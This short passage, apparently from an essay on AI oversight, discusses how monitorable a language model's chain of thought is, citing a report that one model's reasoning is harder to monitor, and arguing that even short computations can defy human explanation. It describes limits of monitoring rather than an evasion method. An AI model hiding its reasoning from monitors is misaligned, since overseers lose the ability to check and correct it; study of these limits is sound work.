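Models of similar depth can also differ in how informative their text is. Sheffield and colleagues report that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's calculation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Greater depth may have contributed to the difficulty of monitoring Astra, but the cause is unclear.

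A short chain of steps isn't necessarily understandable either. Any function of 20 yes/no inputs can be computed in at most 26 steps. One step reverses the inputs that need it, five check every combination of inputs at the same time, and 20 combine the results. This takes about 21 million operations, nearly all of them in parallel. Most of these functions have no description much shorter than the full list of their outputs, so a person could read every input and output and still have no useful account of the 26 steps in between.
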